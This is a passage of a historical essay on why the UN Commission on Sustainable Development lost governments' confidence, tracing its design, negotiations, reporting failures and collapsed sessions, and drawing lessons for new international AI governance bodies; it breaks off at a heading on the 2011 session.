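# Why the UN Commission on Sustainable Development failed, and what international AI bodies can learn from it

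## How the commission was created, 1992 to 1993

The UN Commission on Sustainable Development was a body of 53 governments that met from 1993 to 2013 to follow up the agreements of the 1992 Earth Summit. Governments lost confidence in it, and the UN replaced it with another forum. The UN has since begun to build bodies for artificial intelligence, including a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue of governments. Like the commission, they can assess, discuss and advise, but they cannot compel a state to do anything. Whether they are likely to fail in the same way depends on why the commission failed, and part of the reason is how governments designed it.

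### The Earth Summit and the UN bodies involved

The Earth Summit, officially the UN Conference on Environment and Development, took place in Rio de Janeiro from 3 to 14 June 1992. According to Peter Sand's *UNCED and the Development of International Environmental Law*, it was the largest UN conference up to that time, and it drew over 30,000 people from 176 countries, among them 103 national leaders. It addressed sustainable development, meaning economic development that serves present needs without sacrificing future ones. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration, along with a statement of principles on forests and Agenda 21, an action programme with 40 chapters on subjects ranging from toxic chemicals to the role of trade unions. Agenda 21 was not a treaty, so governments had no legal obligation to follow it.

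In the United Nations' *Agenda 21, Chapter 38* (1992), governments divided the work of following up on the programme between three levels of the UN. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat and a vote, was to make policy on the follow-up and appraise the results. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a smaller body of elected states below the Assembly, was to coordinate the UN's agencies. A new "high-level" Commission on Sustainable Development was to sit below ECOSOC, under Article 68 of the UN Charter, which provides for ECOSOC's commissions.

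This made it a functional commission, the UN's term for an ECOSOC subsidiary with a specific subject. Older ones dealt with statistics, narcotic drugs, human rights and the status of women. A functional commission can debate its subject, collect reports, set up working groups and make recommendations. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the Functional Commissions* (1983), it reports to ECOSOC after each session, normally in no more than 32 pages, and where practicable writes its recommendations as drafts for ECOSOC to approve. It needs ECOSOC's authority to create a sub-commission, and only ECOSOC can amend its rules. The new commission's recommendations would therefore reach the Assembly only through ECOSOC, and the Assembly can generally only make recommendations to states.

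### The founding compromise

Few governments had set out to create a body of this rank. According to Pamela Chasek's *The United Nations Commission on Sustainable Development* (1997), the United Kingdom and the United States opposed any new UN body on principle, and gave way largely because a number of southern governments, some other northern ones and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) kept pressing for one. Maurice Strong, the summit's secretary-general, along with Norway and some developing countries, wanted much more, according to Felix Dodds's *Commission on Sustainable Development* (2013). They hoped either to turn the Trusteeship Council, a UN organ that had supervised dependent territories and had little left to do, into an "Ecological Security Council", or to create a new council of the General Assembly. A group of NGOs then suggested a functional commission as a compromise and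 took the idea to Razali Ismail, the Malaysian ambassador, who won over the Group of 77, the bloc in which developing countries negotiate at the UN.

These two accounts are less independent than they look. Chasek's source for the British and American opposition is an earlier chapter that Dodds co-wrote. Dodds, who attended the summit and every session of the commission, came from the NGO world and gives NGOs the credit. But *Commission of omissions* (1992), published in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth a month after the summit, supports the general picture. It describes early proposals for a powerful commission reporting directly to the General Assembly, and a much weaker one at the end of the talks.

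According to the magazine, resistance came from the South as well as the North. Southern governments disliked the idea of an international agency policing them and feared another intrusive body like the UN's human rights commission. India strongly opposed giving the commission a supervisory role at the national level, but Venezuela, one of the main promoters of the idea, insisted on it, and the clause survived. The Group of 77, the UK and the US all objected to national reporting. "Everybody has a lot to hide," Richard Sandbrook of the International Institute for Environment and Development told the magazine. The compromise was that the commission would "consider information provided by Governments", with national reports given as one example.

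The chapter passed easily because its wording was so soft. The *Daily report for 11 June 1992* from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters attend UN environmental talks, records that the US was pleased with the result and stressed that money for the follow-up should come from reallocating existing funds.

The summit had left the details to the General Assembly, where the argument resumed. Razali chaired the working group, which began discussing the commission on 11 November 1992 and finished on 15 December, twenty days later than planned. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16 December 1992*, many developing countries wanted the commission only to review Agenda 21. Most developed countries also wanted it to promote the Rio Declaration and the forest principles and to recommend new legal instruments where it saw a need. Delegates agreed to the first two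 as part of the review of Agenda 21, but replaced the legal instruments with the weaker phrase "new cooperative arrangements". The Group of 77 proposed a paragraph on finance and technology transfer, which many developed countries thought unnecessary but accepted on condition that it added nothing to Agenda 21.

The longest substantive dispute was over how to organise the sessions. The European Community wanted separate segments, including one on what countries were doing at home. Many members of the Group of 77, and China, refused, partly because they were concerned that such a segment would monitor their compliance. Broadly, the South wanted the commission to examine the North's promises of money, while the North wanted it to examine the South's promises on environmental policy. The negotiators also could not agree on a meeting place, so they settled on "Geneva and/or in New York" and left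 the choice for later.

### What resolution 47/191 set up

The Assembly adopted the outcome on 22 December 1992 as resolution 47/191, the UN General Assembly's *Institutional arrangements to follow up the United Nations Conference* (1992). ECOSOC acted on it seven weeks later. In ECOSOC's *Establishment of the Commission on Sustainable Development* (1993), a decision of 12 February, it gave the commission 53 member states with three-year terms and shared out the seats by region:

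| Regional group | Seats |
|---|---|
| African states | 13 |
| Asian states | 11 |
| Latin American and Caribbean states | 10 |
| Eastern European states | 6 |
| Western European and other states | 13 |

The commission's size caused little controversy, and only the Netherlands argued for a smaller one, with 24 members. The regional shares of seats matched those that ECOSOC's *Regional allocation of seats in the three new subsidiary bodies* (1992) set for its commission on science and technology. ECOSOC elected a third of the members each year, and members could stand for re-election. All other UN members could attend as observers. The commission was to meet once a year for two to three weeks, with ministers taking part.

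The commission's mandate filled more than a dozen sub-paragraphs, which Chasek groups under three tasks. The first was to review progress on Agenda 21 internationally, regionally and within countries, including regular checks on whether rich countries were approaching the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of gross national product in aid. The second was to give policy guidance by recommending what to do next. The third was to hold a dialogue with governments, international organisations and the nine "major groups" from outside central government that Agenda 21 named: women, youth, indigenous peoples, NGOs, local authorities, trade unions, business, scientists and farmers. Chasek considers this mandate very broad for one of ECOSOC's functional commissions. To make it manageable, the Assembly recommended a multi-year programme of work that would cover all of Agenda 21 by 1997.

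The Assembly endorsed a High-level Advisory Board of eminent people from science, industry, finance and other fields to give expert advice to the Secretary-General and, through him, the commission. During the negotiations, China had pointed out that an early draft assigned the board to review how states carried out Agenda 21, which was the commission's own job. The final text limited the board to giving "broad consideration" to the issues.

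### What it lacked

The commission had no money to distribute, so it could document the funding gap for Agenda 21 every year but had no means of closing it. Its secretariat was to be funded from the UN's regular budget and use existing resources as far as possible. The only expense ECOSOC raised in its founding decision was travel for one representative of each member state. Dodds recalls that Strong had put the cost of Agenda 21 at $625 billion a year, of which $125 billion was to pass from developed to developing countries. Official aid at the time of the summit was about $60 billion. It fell afterwards and did not return to that level until 2002.

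The commission also could not direct the rest of the UN or the international lenders, which had the staff in the field and the money to lend. Coordinating the UN agencies was ECOSOC's job, and the agencies answered to their own governing bodies. In Agenda 21, governments had written that all UN bodies "should be required" to publish regular reports on their part in the programme. But six months later, in resolution 47/191, the Assembly *requested* the specialised agencies to adjust their programmes and make reports available, *invited* governing bodies to see that regular reporting took place, and *invited* the World Bank and other lenders to report to the commission.

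States took on no duty to comply, or even to report. In the UN General Assembly debate that November, South Korea had asked for a "sufficiently empowered" organ and for targets and schedules in place of speeches. The commission's first meeting, a three-day session in February 1993 to organise its work, showed that most governments were far from accepting this. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 February 1993*, India wanted to strike an item on guidelines for national reports from the agenda because Agenda 21 did not provide for any, and China and Uganda took similar positions. Australia thought guidelines would help. The European Community tried to remove the word "voluntary" from the same item. Chasek explains that many developing countries feared donors would make aid depend on what the reports contained.

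A body with so few powers depends heavily on the people governments send. Lee Kimball, an analyst at the World Resources Institute in Washington, argued in 1992 that they would have to know the issues, stay from year to year and be "well connected to power and influence at home". She thought too much finger-pointing would undermine the commission's work, but she saw real value in a regular public forum whose documents compared promises with results, since the publicity would put pressure on governments. This hope was reasonable at the time, although it depended on reports that governments were not required to write.

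### Voting and consensus

UN bodies often adopt texts by consensus, meaning without a vote because no state formally objects, but the commission did not have to, so its members did not each hold a veto. ECOSOC's *Procedural arrangements for the Commission on Sustainable Development* (1993), adopted the day ECOSOC created the commission, applied the ordinary rules of the functional commissions and added some on the participation of outside organisations. NGOs, for instance, could attend, and could speak with the chair's permission and the members' consent, but had no role in negotiations.

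Those ordinary rules provide for majority voting. Under rule 57, the commission must vote on a proposal if any member asks, and may otherwise adopt it without a vote. Rule 58 requires a simple majority of members present and voting, not counting abstentions. Rule 62 allows any representative to have parts of a proposal voted on separately, so a state that disliked one passage in a long text could have forced a vote on that passage alone. The commission worked by consensus out of habit, and a single state could block a text only as long as no other member called for a vote.

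There were good reasons for the habit. African, Asian, and Latin American and Caribbean states held 34 of the 53 seats, so a united South could have outvoted the North even without Japan, which sits in the Asian group. But it would have gained little by passing a recommendation that the rich countries had voted against and that still needed ECOSOC's approval. The recommendations had no legal force, so their value depended mostly on the agreement of the states that had to act on them.

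A body that works by consensus can also act over an objection. At Rio, Saudi Arabia objected to Agenda 21's chapter on the atmosphere. Several delegations replied that consensus did not require unanimity, and the negotiating committee adopted the chapter, subject to Saudi reservations. How much one objector can obstruct depends partly on the chair and on how patient the other delegations still are.

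In February 1993, as its first piece of business, the commission elected Razali as chair unanimously, without a vote. There had been talk of a rival western candidate, but none came forward. The choice of chair did go to a vote one evening in May 2007, after the commission closed a session that had failed to agree on a policy text. Within the hour, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 April* (2007), members elected Zimbabwe's environment minister as the next chair by secret ballot, at the European Union's request. The count was 26 to 21, with three abstentions.

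## The first decade: what the commission achieved, 1993 to 2002

Each of the commission's nine sessions from 1993 to 2001 produced agreed texts. By 1997 these came to more than 400 pages. Most had little effect outside the UN, but on a few subjects the texts contributed to a treaty or led to a new international body.

At its first full session, in June 1993, the commission sorted the 40 chapters of Agenda 21 into nine groups. It discussed general subjects such as finance and technology transfer every year, and more specific ones in a single year each: freshwater and toxic chemicals in 1994, forests and land in 1995, the atmosphere and oceans in 1996. After the General Assembly reviewed Agenda 21 at a special session in 1997, governments narrowed the programme to a few themes a year, including oceans in 1999 and energy in 2001. Chasek thinks the commission markedly lacked priorities under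 the first programme because that programme was meant to cover everything.

### Chemicals, forests and oceans

At its 1994 session, chaired by Klaus Töpfer, then Germany's environment minister, the commission considered "prior informed consent". Under this procedure, exporters may send certain hazardous chemicals only to countries whose governments have agreed to receive them. The commission recommended that the responsible UN bodies seek to make the then-voluntary procedure legally binding, and governments did so in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998.

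The commission's part in the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which covers long-lived poisons such as DDT, is harder to establish. Dodds credits the commission with pushing for both this treaty and the Rotterdam Convention. But Chasek mentions only prior informed consent in her account of the 1994 session, and she names the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as the body that shaped the agenda on persistent pollutants. The Norwegian political scientist Steinar Andresen, in *The Effectiveness of UN Environmental Institutions* (2007), likewise gives UNEP a key part in creating the chemicals treaties and does not list chemicals among the commission's achievements. The commission encouraged countries to consider signing the Stockholm Convention in April 2001, less than a month before the signing ceremony. It probably deserves some credit for the Rotterdam Convention and rather little for the Stockholm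 one.

The forest talks were more clearly the commission's own work. At Rio, governments had agreed only on a non-binding statement of principles on forests. In April 1995 the commission set up an Intergovernmental Panel on Forests and gave it two years to work out options for action. Eleven other intergovernmental processes supported the panel, and it had more than 200 technical reports to draw on. It reached consensus on most of its issues. An Intergovernmental Forum on Forests took over in 1997. The commission considered the forum's conclusions in 2000 and recommended a new intergovernmental body, which became the UN Forum on Forests and first met for substantive work in June 2001.

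Six years of forest talks had mainly produced another forum for discussion. Andresen points out that the panel and its successor made many recommendations with few results, and that governments dealt with illegal logging, a key issue, elsewhere. He still credits the commission with following up a subject that governments had left unfinished at Rio.

The 1999 session had a similar result for oceans. Delegates wanted a better annual debate on ocean policy, and their proposal led to an informal consultative process under the General Assembly. Dodds values it because it used the commission's rules on participation, which let outside organisations do far more than the Assembly's rules normally allow. Andresen expected it to have little practical effect, since many treaties and organisations already dealt with fisheries and the marine environment. Both may be right, because the process could make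 the debate in New York more open without changing who sets fishing quotas.

The commission also achieved smaller results. In 1994 it asked for a worldwide assessment of freshwater, which it received in 1997. Chasek credits the commission with drawing attention to freshwater and energy, both of which Rio had largely neglected. It also encouraged countries to phase out leaded petrol. According to Dodds, it adopted consumer guidelines on sustainable consumption, which the General Assembly then took up, and held the first UN-level discussions of sustainable tourism.

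### The work between sessions

The commission could not have done this work in its two or three weeks a year in New York alone. In 1993 it expected finance and technology transfer to be the most contentious subjects of the following year, so it created a working group of government experts to prepare them. From 1994 there were two such groups, one for the next session's main theme and one for finance and technology. By 1999 they also prepared the negotiations. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22 February* (1999), the groups met for two weeks before that year's session and produced co-chairs' summaries and "elements" for draft decisions on tourism, consumption and oceans, so delegates had a text to start from.

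Governments also offered to host meetings on parts of the agenda, and specialists met separately. The 1998 decision on freshwater, for example, drew on reports from a working group and an expert meeting in Harare, both of which the commission welcomed in the UN record of the session. Inside the UN, a "task manager" system made one agency responsible for the background report on each subject. The Food and Agriculture Organization, for instance, covered forests and farming. Many people praised the system, but others complained that the agencies often consulted each other little and that the reports varied greatly in accuracy.

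Chasek found that participants had some success in connecting subjects, such as forests and the money to protect them, only at the meetings hosted by governments. Debate in the commission itself rarely reached that level. Most delegates there were diplomats, who often did not consult their capitals or the people who understood the problems. Preparation helped only as long as delegations accepted its results, and by 2001 some participants were calling the working groups "completely useless".

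### The energy agreement of 2001

Energy was a severe test of these methods. Nitin Desai, the UN official in charge of economic and social affairs, told delegates that the UN had never discussed it at a political level. Oil exporters, nuclear powers and countries without reliable electricity had much at stake, and governments allowed two years to prepare. According to Karlsson's *Official CSD 9 Preparations*, the 1999 session set up a group of government experts, open to all states, with a five-member bureau drawn from the UN's regional groups. The experts wrote the draft decision that negotiators worked from at the ninth session, CSD-9, in April 2001.

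According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–28 April 2001* (2001), the European Union introduced many proposals on the first day of drafting that delegates had not agreed in the preparatory meetings, and the Group of 77 and the United States objected. The Argentine diplomat Gustavo Ainchil led a small group that spent two days on nuclear energy. Towards the end, delegates traded concessions across five draft decisions, on energy, transport, the atmosphere, information and international cooperation. They adopted all five at 8:40 on a Saturday morning, after a final stretch of about 24 hours.

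Delegates reached consensus partly by cutting passages from the energy text on energy efficiency standards, on reducing air pollutants and on phasing out harmful subsidies in developed countries. Where they disagreed over money and technology transfer, they copied wording from earlier UN documents. Japan and Russia opposed any mention of transporting nuclear waste, so the transport decision refers to "hazardous substances" instead. Delegates found no compromise on the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty from which the United States had just withdrawn. So the chair of that drafting group, David Stuart of Australia, kept the original sentence, which only noted that negotiations were under way.

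Only a list of options survived, covering access to energy, efficiency, renewables, fossil fuels, nuclear power and rural supply, and each country could choose among them. Several delegates from developed countries blamed the influence of oil exporters within the Group of 77, and some members of the Group hinted at their own frustration with its position. Other delegates thought that any agreement on such a contentious subject was significant progress. Their view looks more reasonable now than it may have then, because governments returned to energy in 2007 and failed to agree.

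### Stakeholder dialogues

The commission was unusually open to people outside government. In 1997 it held formal sessions between governments and each major group. In 1998, at CSD-6, it introduced "multi-stakeholder dialogues", which brought several groups together on the year's theme. Dodds recalls that the commission set aside twelve hours for the dialogues at the start of the session. In 2001 each group began with a short presentation, and two governments responded. A general discussion followed, and the groups finished with recommendations, which the chair later summarised. Scientists took part for the first time that year, alongside business, trade unions, NGOs and local authorities.

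The dialogues' weak point was getting their results into the negotiated text. The 1999 session opened with a dialogue on tourism, held over four meetings (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 19–30 April 1999*, 1999). A week later, according to an NGO newsletter published by Stakeholder Forum (1999), the acting chair read out a draft on tourism that included none of the dialogue's results, only conclusions from the preparatory meeting in February. Even governments were stunned, the newsletter reported. The dialogue may still have had some influence, since the Bulletin later credited the dialogues with prompting initiatives on tourism and agriculture. In 2001 the EU defended its transport proposals by saying that they came from the dialogues, but other governments rejected many of them.

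Attendance at the dialogues was also poor. Andresen notes that many diplomats stayed away, as did some of the more important environmental NGOs, which did not take the commission seriously. Few groups came from developing countries, because many could not afford the trip or did not know that the meetings mattered. Businesses had been more engaged before Rio, but saw little reason to send more than one or two people to a commission whose decisions hardly affected them. Farmers, trade unions and indigenous peoples mostly had umbrella organisations speak for them, and Chasek compares those organisations' representatives to diplomats.

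Even so, Chasek considers dialogue the task the commission performed best. She also saw an effect on domestic politics in some countries. NGOs that disliked what their government's delegates were doing in New York could tell their members, who then pressed the government to explain itself or change its position. Some government delegates thought NGOs should do more of this and spend less time trying to edit the text, since NGOs had no part in the decision.

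### National reporting

The commission's first task was to review what countries had done about Agenda 21, and it had weaker tools for this than for any of its other tasks. The dispute over reporting guidelines resumed at the June 1993 session, where many developing countries insisted on voluntary reports without a standard format. The Group of 77, still worried about aid, did not want anyone to examine individual reports or compare countries. Australia and the Nordic countries wanted brief reports limited to the year's subjects.

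The resulting compromise listed guidelines for the secretariat's analysis but let each government decide how much to report and how often. The commission set a limit of 50 pages, and in August 1993 the UN Secretary-General wrote to governments suggesting a format. The secretariat combined the reports it received into summaries of general trends. Chasek, drawing on work by Helge Ole Bergesen and Trond Botnen, judges these too general to support any meaningful conclusion, and they played only a marginal role when the commission met. This was predictable, because the summaries were not allowed to compare countries and so could not show ministers which ones were behind.

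The secretariat later published its own count in the United Nations' *Evolution of National Reporting* (2008). These are the years for which its figures are clear:

| Year | Countries reporting |
|---|---|
| 1992, for the Earth Summit | 169 reports |
| 1994 | 26 |
| 1999 | 43 |
| 2000 | 53 |
| 2001 | 45 |
| 2002, for the Johannesburg summit | 140 |

Chasek gives 53 reports for 1995. The secretariat's figures for the mid-1990s range from 24 to 54, but none matches hers, so the two may have counted differently. By either count, no more than about a third of the UN's members reported in an ordinary year. The jump in 2002 is also less impressive than it looks, because that year's submissions were "country profiles", many of which the secretariat had drafted from earlier reports and sent to governments to check and complete.

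Andresen cites figures showing that 114 countries reported at least once between 1993 and 1997, and 149 between 1998 and 2002. Most reported more than once. Few governments refused outright to report, but the commission could not count on any particular country to report on a subject in the year it discussed that subject.

The secretariat sent out its questions for the energy session in three languages, 17 months before the deadline. By mid-March 2001, a month before the session, it had received 45 national reports, according to the United Nations' *National reporting to the Commission on Sustainable Development* (2001). Britain, France, Japan, Russia and Iran had reported, but the United States, China, India, Germany and Saudi Arabia had not. For its overview of energy trends, the secretariat used reports going back to 1997, which gave it 79 reports.

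Poor administration had been part of the problem earlier. According to the United Nations' *National reporting to the Commission on Sustainable Development* (1999), the Spanish translation of the guidelines for the 1999 session came out in November 1998, the month the reports were due. The secretariat had to extend the deadline, and it received 43 reports. In 2001 countries had much longer notice but submitted only two more, so late paperwork was probably not the main obstacle. The commission suspected that poorer countries lacked staff and money, and it asked the UN Development Programme to help them.

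The content of the reports was also uneven. Governments reported on themselves, with no agreed baseline for measuring progress. Andresen, citing the lawyer Farhana Yamin, says that the reports often had gaps but that outright falsification seems to have been rare. Reporting had some value for the countries that took part, since it made ministries talk to each other and gave the countries a record of their own progress.

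The commission made some progress towards real scrutiny. Governments began to present their reports in person and take comments from other governments and from major groups, which Chasek calls a crude form of peer review. The practice had apparently lapsed by 2002, when the national officials responsible for reporting asked the commission to bring it back. The commission also won acceptance for indicators, standard measures of progress that many developing countries had refused to discuss at Rio. The secretariat developed a working list of 134, and 22 countries tested them. In 2001, however, governments still feared for their aid, eight years after the first argument over reports. Delegates wrote into their decision that the indicators were for voluntary national use only and must not lead to conditions of any kind, including financial ones.

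Governments had never accepted a duty to report to the commission. Dodds later wrote that it lost momentum after 2003 partly because it dropped "mandatory" reporting, but if anything changed then, it was governments' willingness to report.

### Two verdicts from the same evidence

Chasek wrote the earliest of the main evaluations, in 1997. She reviewed the existing literature and interviewed UN officials, government delegates and people from NGOs. Her interviewees, most of whom spoke off the record, included Dodds. Chasek found the commission strongest on dialogue, mixed on policy guidance and weak at setting priorities, and she did not think it had yet become a major force outside the UN.

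In her 2005 master's thesis at the University of Oslo, *The commission on sustainable development*, Stine Madland Kaasa measured the commission's decision-making from 1993 to 2001 against the three tasks in its mandate. She rated it "medium" overall and tested three explanations for that result: the commission's design, the distribution of power among its members, and the leadership of individuals. Each explained part of the result, but they affected one another so much that she could not say which mattered most.

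Two years later, Andresen reviewed roughly the same decade and concluded that the commission had achieved little of what it was meant to do. He rated the effectiveness of UN environmental institutions as quite low, and the commission's as especially low. He drew on interviews and earlier studies, and based part of his evaluation of the commission on research by Kaasa, whose thesis he had supervised. Their disagreement is therefore more about the standard each applied than about the facts.

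Kaasa classed sustainable development as a "malign" problem, meaning that it involves conflicting interests and is hard to understand, so she gave some credit for a middling result. She thought the commission had been significant in advancing the subject, even though its achievements looked modest compared with its mandate. Andresen considered monitoring the core of the commission's work, so he gave the failure of reporting a lot of weight. He pointed out that effective reporting was possible, since the climate treaty had a relatively successful system with independent review teams. He also gave the commission little credit for discussing subjects that stronger institutions already handled.

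Andresen's standard is better for judging whether such a body is worth having, because it takes account of what other institutions can do. But he measured what the institutions produced, such as programmes and recommendations, and did not try to trace their effect on government behaviour or the environment. Neither he nor Kaasa could show what forest or chemicals policy would have looked like without the commission.

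### Early warnings

Many ministers attended the commission's sessions in these years, but most were responsible for the environment. More than 50 ministers and senior officials came in 1995, and *Commission on Sustainable Development (CSD-9), 2001*, a page by the gender and energy network ENERGIA, mentions environment ministers from at least 60 countries. Ministers of finance, trade or agriculture, who controlled much of what Agenda 21 covered, rarely attended, and neither the World Bank nor the International Monetary Fund gave the commission the attention it needed. Chasek traces this to the way governments divide up their own work. Because members kept these subjects in separate ministries, the commission could hardly deal with them together.

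The commission originally elected each chair at the start of a session, to serve until the next session began. A new chair had to run the meeting with no time to prepare, then spent a year on initiatives that would mature under a successor, who might not care about them. ECOSOC fixed this in 1997 by changing the rule. Bedrich Moldan, the Czech chair of the 2001 session, took up the post in May 2000 and had almost a year to prepare.

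The commission did not solve Agenda 21's funding shortage. In 1994 it acknowledged that funding was well below what the programme required. By 1997 developed countries were trying to shift much of the burden to private investors, and Chasek thought that this and the fall in aid had helped to discredit the idea of sustainable development among developing countries. In 2001 delegates again called for developed countries to reach the UN's aid target, while the United States tried to limit the wording to countries that had accepted the target.

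By then many participants had lost patience. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported general agreement at the end of CSD-9 that it was time to "radically restructure" the commission, and an EU delegate said governments were asking whether the commission was worth the effort. Participants suggested taking on fewer issues at each session, choosing only new subjects that no other body covered, relying less on old text and meeting outside New York, away from the diplomats posted there who dominated the talks. The next chance to redesign the commission was the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg in 2002.

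## The second decade: fixed agendas and two failed sessions, 2003 to 2011

At the Johannesburg summit in 2002, governments kept the commission but told it to spend more time checking whether countries were carrying out what they had already agreed, take on fewer subjects, and negotiate only every second year. The commission turned these instructions into a work programme at its eleventh session, CSD-11, in the spring of 2003. The programme had seven two-year cycles and was planned to run to 2017. The commission completed only four, and two of those ended without a policy agreement.

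### The programme of 2003

Each cycle began with a review year, in which delegates discussed countries' progress on a set of themes and the obstacles they faced. The chair wrote a summary of the discussion, so delegates did not have to negotiate an outcome. Early in the second year, the policy year, governments held a preparatory meeting to draft a text, which they negotiated at the main session in April or May.

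This split was meant to give the review of progress its own year. In the United Nations' *Follow-up to the World Summit on Sustainable Development* (2003), which set out the options for CSD-11, the Secretary-General argued that a review needed open discussion and people with experience of running programmes. The policy year would then focus on the problems the review had found. For example, if a review of tourism showed that countries were struggling with waste and investment, delegates would negotiate measures on those two problems rather than on tourism in general.

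Fixing the themes in advance gave governments, UN agencies and regional meetings time to prepare, and the commission no longer had to argue about its next agenda at every policy session. The new regional meetings would bring in people who did not usually come to New York. Delegates also agreed to consider twelve cross-cutting issues in every cycle to keep the subjects connected. These included poverty, gender equality and "means of implementation", the UN's term for the money, technology and training needed to carry out commitments.

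The Secretary-General had warned that an agenda set eight to ten years ahead would leave little room for new problems, and that it might be hard to choose good themes for the later cycles. He suggested that the commission could instead choose the next cycle's themes at the end of each policy year, or fix one or two themes per cycle and leave another open. The EU and several other delegations preferred the second option.

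Delegates instead adopted something more rigid than any of his options. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2003), most of the developed countries outside the EU wanted one theme per cycle, the EU wanted three, and the Group of 77 wanted six. The developed countries argued that a narrow agenda would attract ministers from outside the environment ministries. A spokesman for the Group of 77 replied that at one theme per cycle the commission would need 50 years to get through the list. The negotiators finished at 4:30 on the last morning, having settled on three to six themes per cycle:

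| Cycle | Themes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | Water, sanitation, human settlements | Agreement |
| 2006–2007 | Energy, industrial development, air pollution, climate change | No agreement |
| 2008–2009 | Agriculture, rural development, land, drought, desertification, Africa | Agreement |
| 2010–2011 | Transport, chemicals, waste, mining, sustainable consumption and production | No agreement |
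| 2012–2013 | Forests, biodiversity, biotechnology, tourism, mountains | Not completed |
| 2014–2015 | Oceans, marine resources, small island states, disasters | Not held |
| 2016–2017 | Overall appraisal | Not held |

The themes for 2010 to 2015 would remain in place "unless otherwise agreed". Because the commission worked by consensus, any state that wanted to keep a theme had a good chance of doing so. In 2007, six former chairs recommended that governments review the commission's role and take stock of the first two cycles. In 2011, the commission approved an agenda for its next session that still used the themes from the 2003 list.

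Delegates also weakened two parts of the design. The Secretary-General had proposed replacing the old working groups with forums where delegates could question experts before a policy session. The commission instead chose a preparatory meeting where governments would produce a negotiating text. It also kept national reporting voluntary. Switzerland, supported by the EU and Canada, wanted the commission to consider new methods such as peer review, but the Group of 77, the United States and Australia called this premature. The commission therefore had no better information for its year of review than it had before.

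### Agreement on water, 2005

The first cycle produced a resolution on water, sanitation and human settlements, which delegates adopted at CSD-13 in April 2005. The resolution fills about fourteen pages of the official report (United Nations, 2005).

Many participants nevertheless thought the recommendations lacked specifics, according to Down To Earth's *The jinx of 13 sustained*. A group of international NGOs that included WWF and WaterAid complained that governments had failed to put "names or dates" to any of the actions needed. This was a poor start for a programme meant to speed up implementation. The Secretary-General had said in 2003 that the commission's decisions would have to become far more specific. The new cycle gave delegates more time to write those decisions, but it did not make governments more willing to commit themselves.

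### Failure on energy and climate, 2007

At CSD-9 in 2001, governments agreed on energy by dropping the most contentious passages. When they returned to the subject at CSD-15, from 30 April to 11 May 2007, they also had to negotiate on climate change, air pollution and industry. Oil prices had almost tripled in three years. The EU, led by Germany, wanted firm commitments, partly because no UN body was responsible for energy.

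The session was in difficulty before it opened. At the preparatory meeting the chair, Qatar's energy minister Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah, had issued a summary that drew criticism from many sides and that the EU considered incomplete, according to World Nuclear News' *CSD-15 ends in disagreement*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded the main disputes at the session itself:

| Proposal | In favour | Against | Outcome of the talks |
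|---|---|---|---|
| Targets with deadlines for renewable energy, efficiency and access to energy | EU, small island states, Malaysia | Azerbaijan, Japan, Russia, US | No agreement |
| A mechanism to review progress on energy | EU | Australia, Canada, Japan, US | No agreement |
| Nuclear power as part of the energy mix | Pakistan, Algeria, Chile, Argentina | EU, small island states | No agreement |
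| Action on aviation and shipping pollution beyond the two UN agencies responsible | EU | US, Russia and others | No agreement |
| A call for a new climate agreement to follow the Kyoto Protocol's first period | EU, Switzerland | Australia, Canada, Japan and the US, which wanted to leave it to the climate treaty | EU dropped it |
| New and additional money for climate action in developing countries | Group of 77 | Many developed countries | No agreement |

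The Group of 77 was itself divided. Its oil exporters stressed fossil fuels, several other members wanted nuclear power, and the small island states opposed both. Cuba and Brazil argued over biofuels. These divisions made it difficult to form small drafting groups early in the session. The organisers made matters worse by giving revised drafts only to the coordinators of the negotiating groups. Other participants had to follow the text on a conference screen that showed one page at a time.

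Delegates did settle some points. Saudi Arabia had wanted the text to call the future role of fossil fuels "dominant", but accepted "important". Delegates broadly agreed on reducing indoor smoke from cooking fires, which especially harms women and children. They also agreed to return to energy in the 2010–2011 and 2014–2015 cycles.

On the last evening Al-Attiyah presented a 21-page compromise and told delegates that they could not "change a word". The text recognised a role for voluntary targets, but without deadlines, and left out the review mechanism, nuclear power, aviation and shipping. He handed the meeting to a vice-chair soon afterwards. After consultations, the Group of 77 accepted the text on the understanding that the procedure would not set a precedent, and the United States, Canada and Mexico also accepted it. The EU rejected it, saying that it neither dealt with the problems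 nor met the world's expectations, and so did Switzerland, which said that it weakened earlier wording.

After the United States, Russia and others had blocked strong commitments, the EU rejected the weaker text that remained. It had some reason to, since there was little point in discussing climate change at the commission if the commission could only refer the subject to the treaty that already covered it. But the EU had already conceded most of its climate demands, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin concluded that the EU had wanted more than the commission could deliver, or was perhaps ever designed to deliver. Rejecting the text also meant losing the agreement to return to energy, which was not among the themes of the 2010–2011 cycle.

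The session ended with a chair's summary instead of a decision, and an NGO speaker described the cycle as "two years of wasted hot air". Immediately afterwards, Africa's candidate, Zimbabwe's environment minister Francis Nhema, won the secret ballot for the next chair by 26 votes to 21. The EU said his election would damage the commission's work and credibility. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected that a government with Zimbabwe's record on "good governance" and the "rule of law" could not provide the leadership the commission needed.

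The practical damage was probably limited, because Nhema's 2008 session fell in a review year and had no policy text to negotiate. But several of the commission's richest members had publicly declared no confidence in its chair, an hour after the commission failed to agree on energy.

### Agreement on agriculture and land, 2009

In May 2009, CSD-17 adopted recommendations on agriculture, rural development, land, drought, desertification and Africa. This agreement also depended on a package text from the chair, a single document covering all the subjects, which delegates had to accept or reject as a whole. The text included a passage on the rights of peoples living under "colonial and foreign occupation", which the Arab states wanted and several developed countries found barely acceptable.

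The agreement had little effect. Two years later, some delegations complained that UN institutions ignored the commission's decisions, citing the lack of follow-up to the 2009 recommendations on sustainable agriculture. But the session showed that the commission could still agree on a text. It also produced wording on occupation that the Arab states would expect to see again.

### How CSD-19 failed, May 2011

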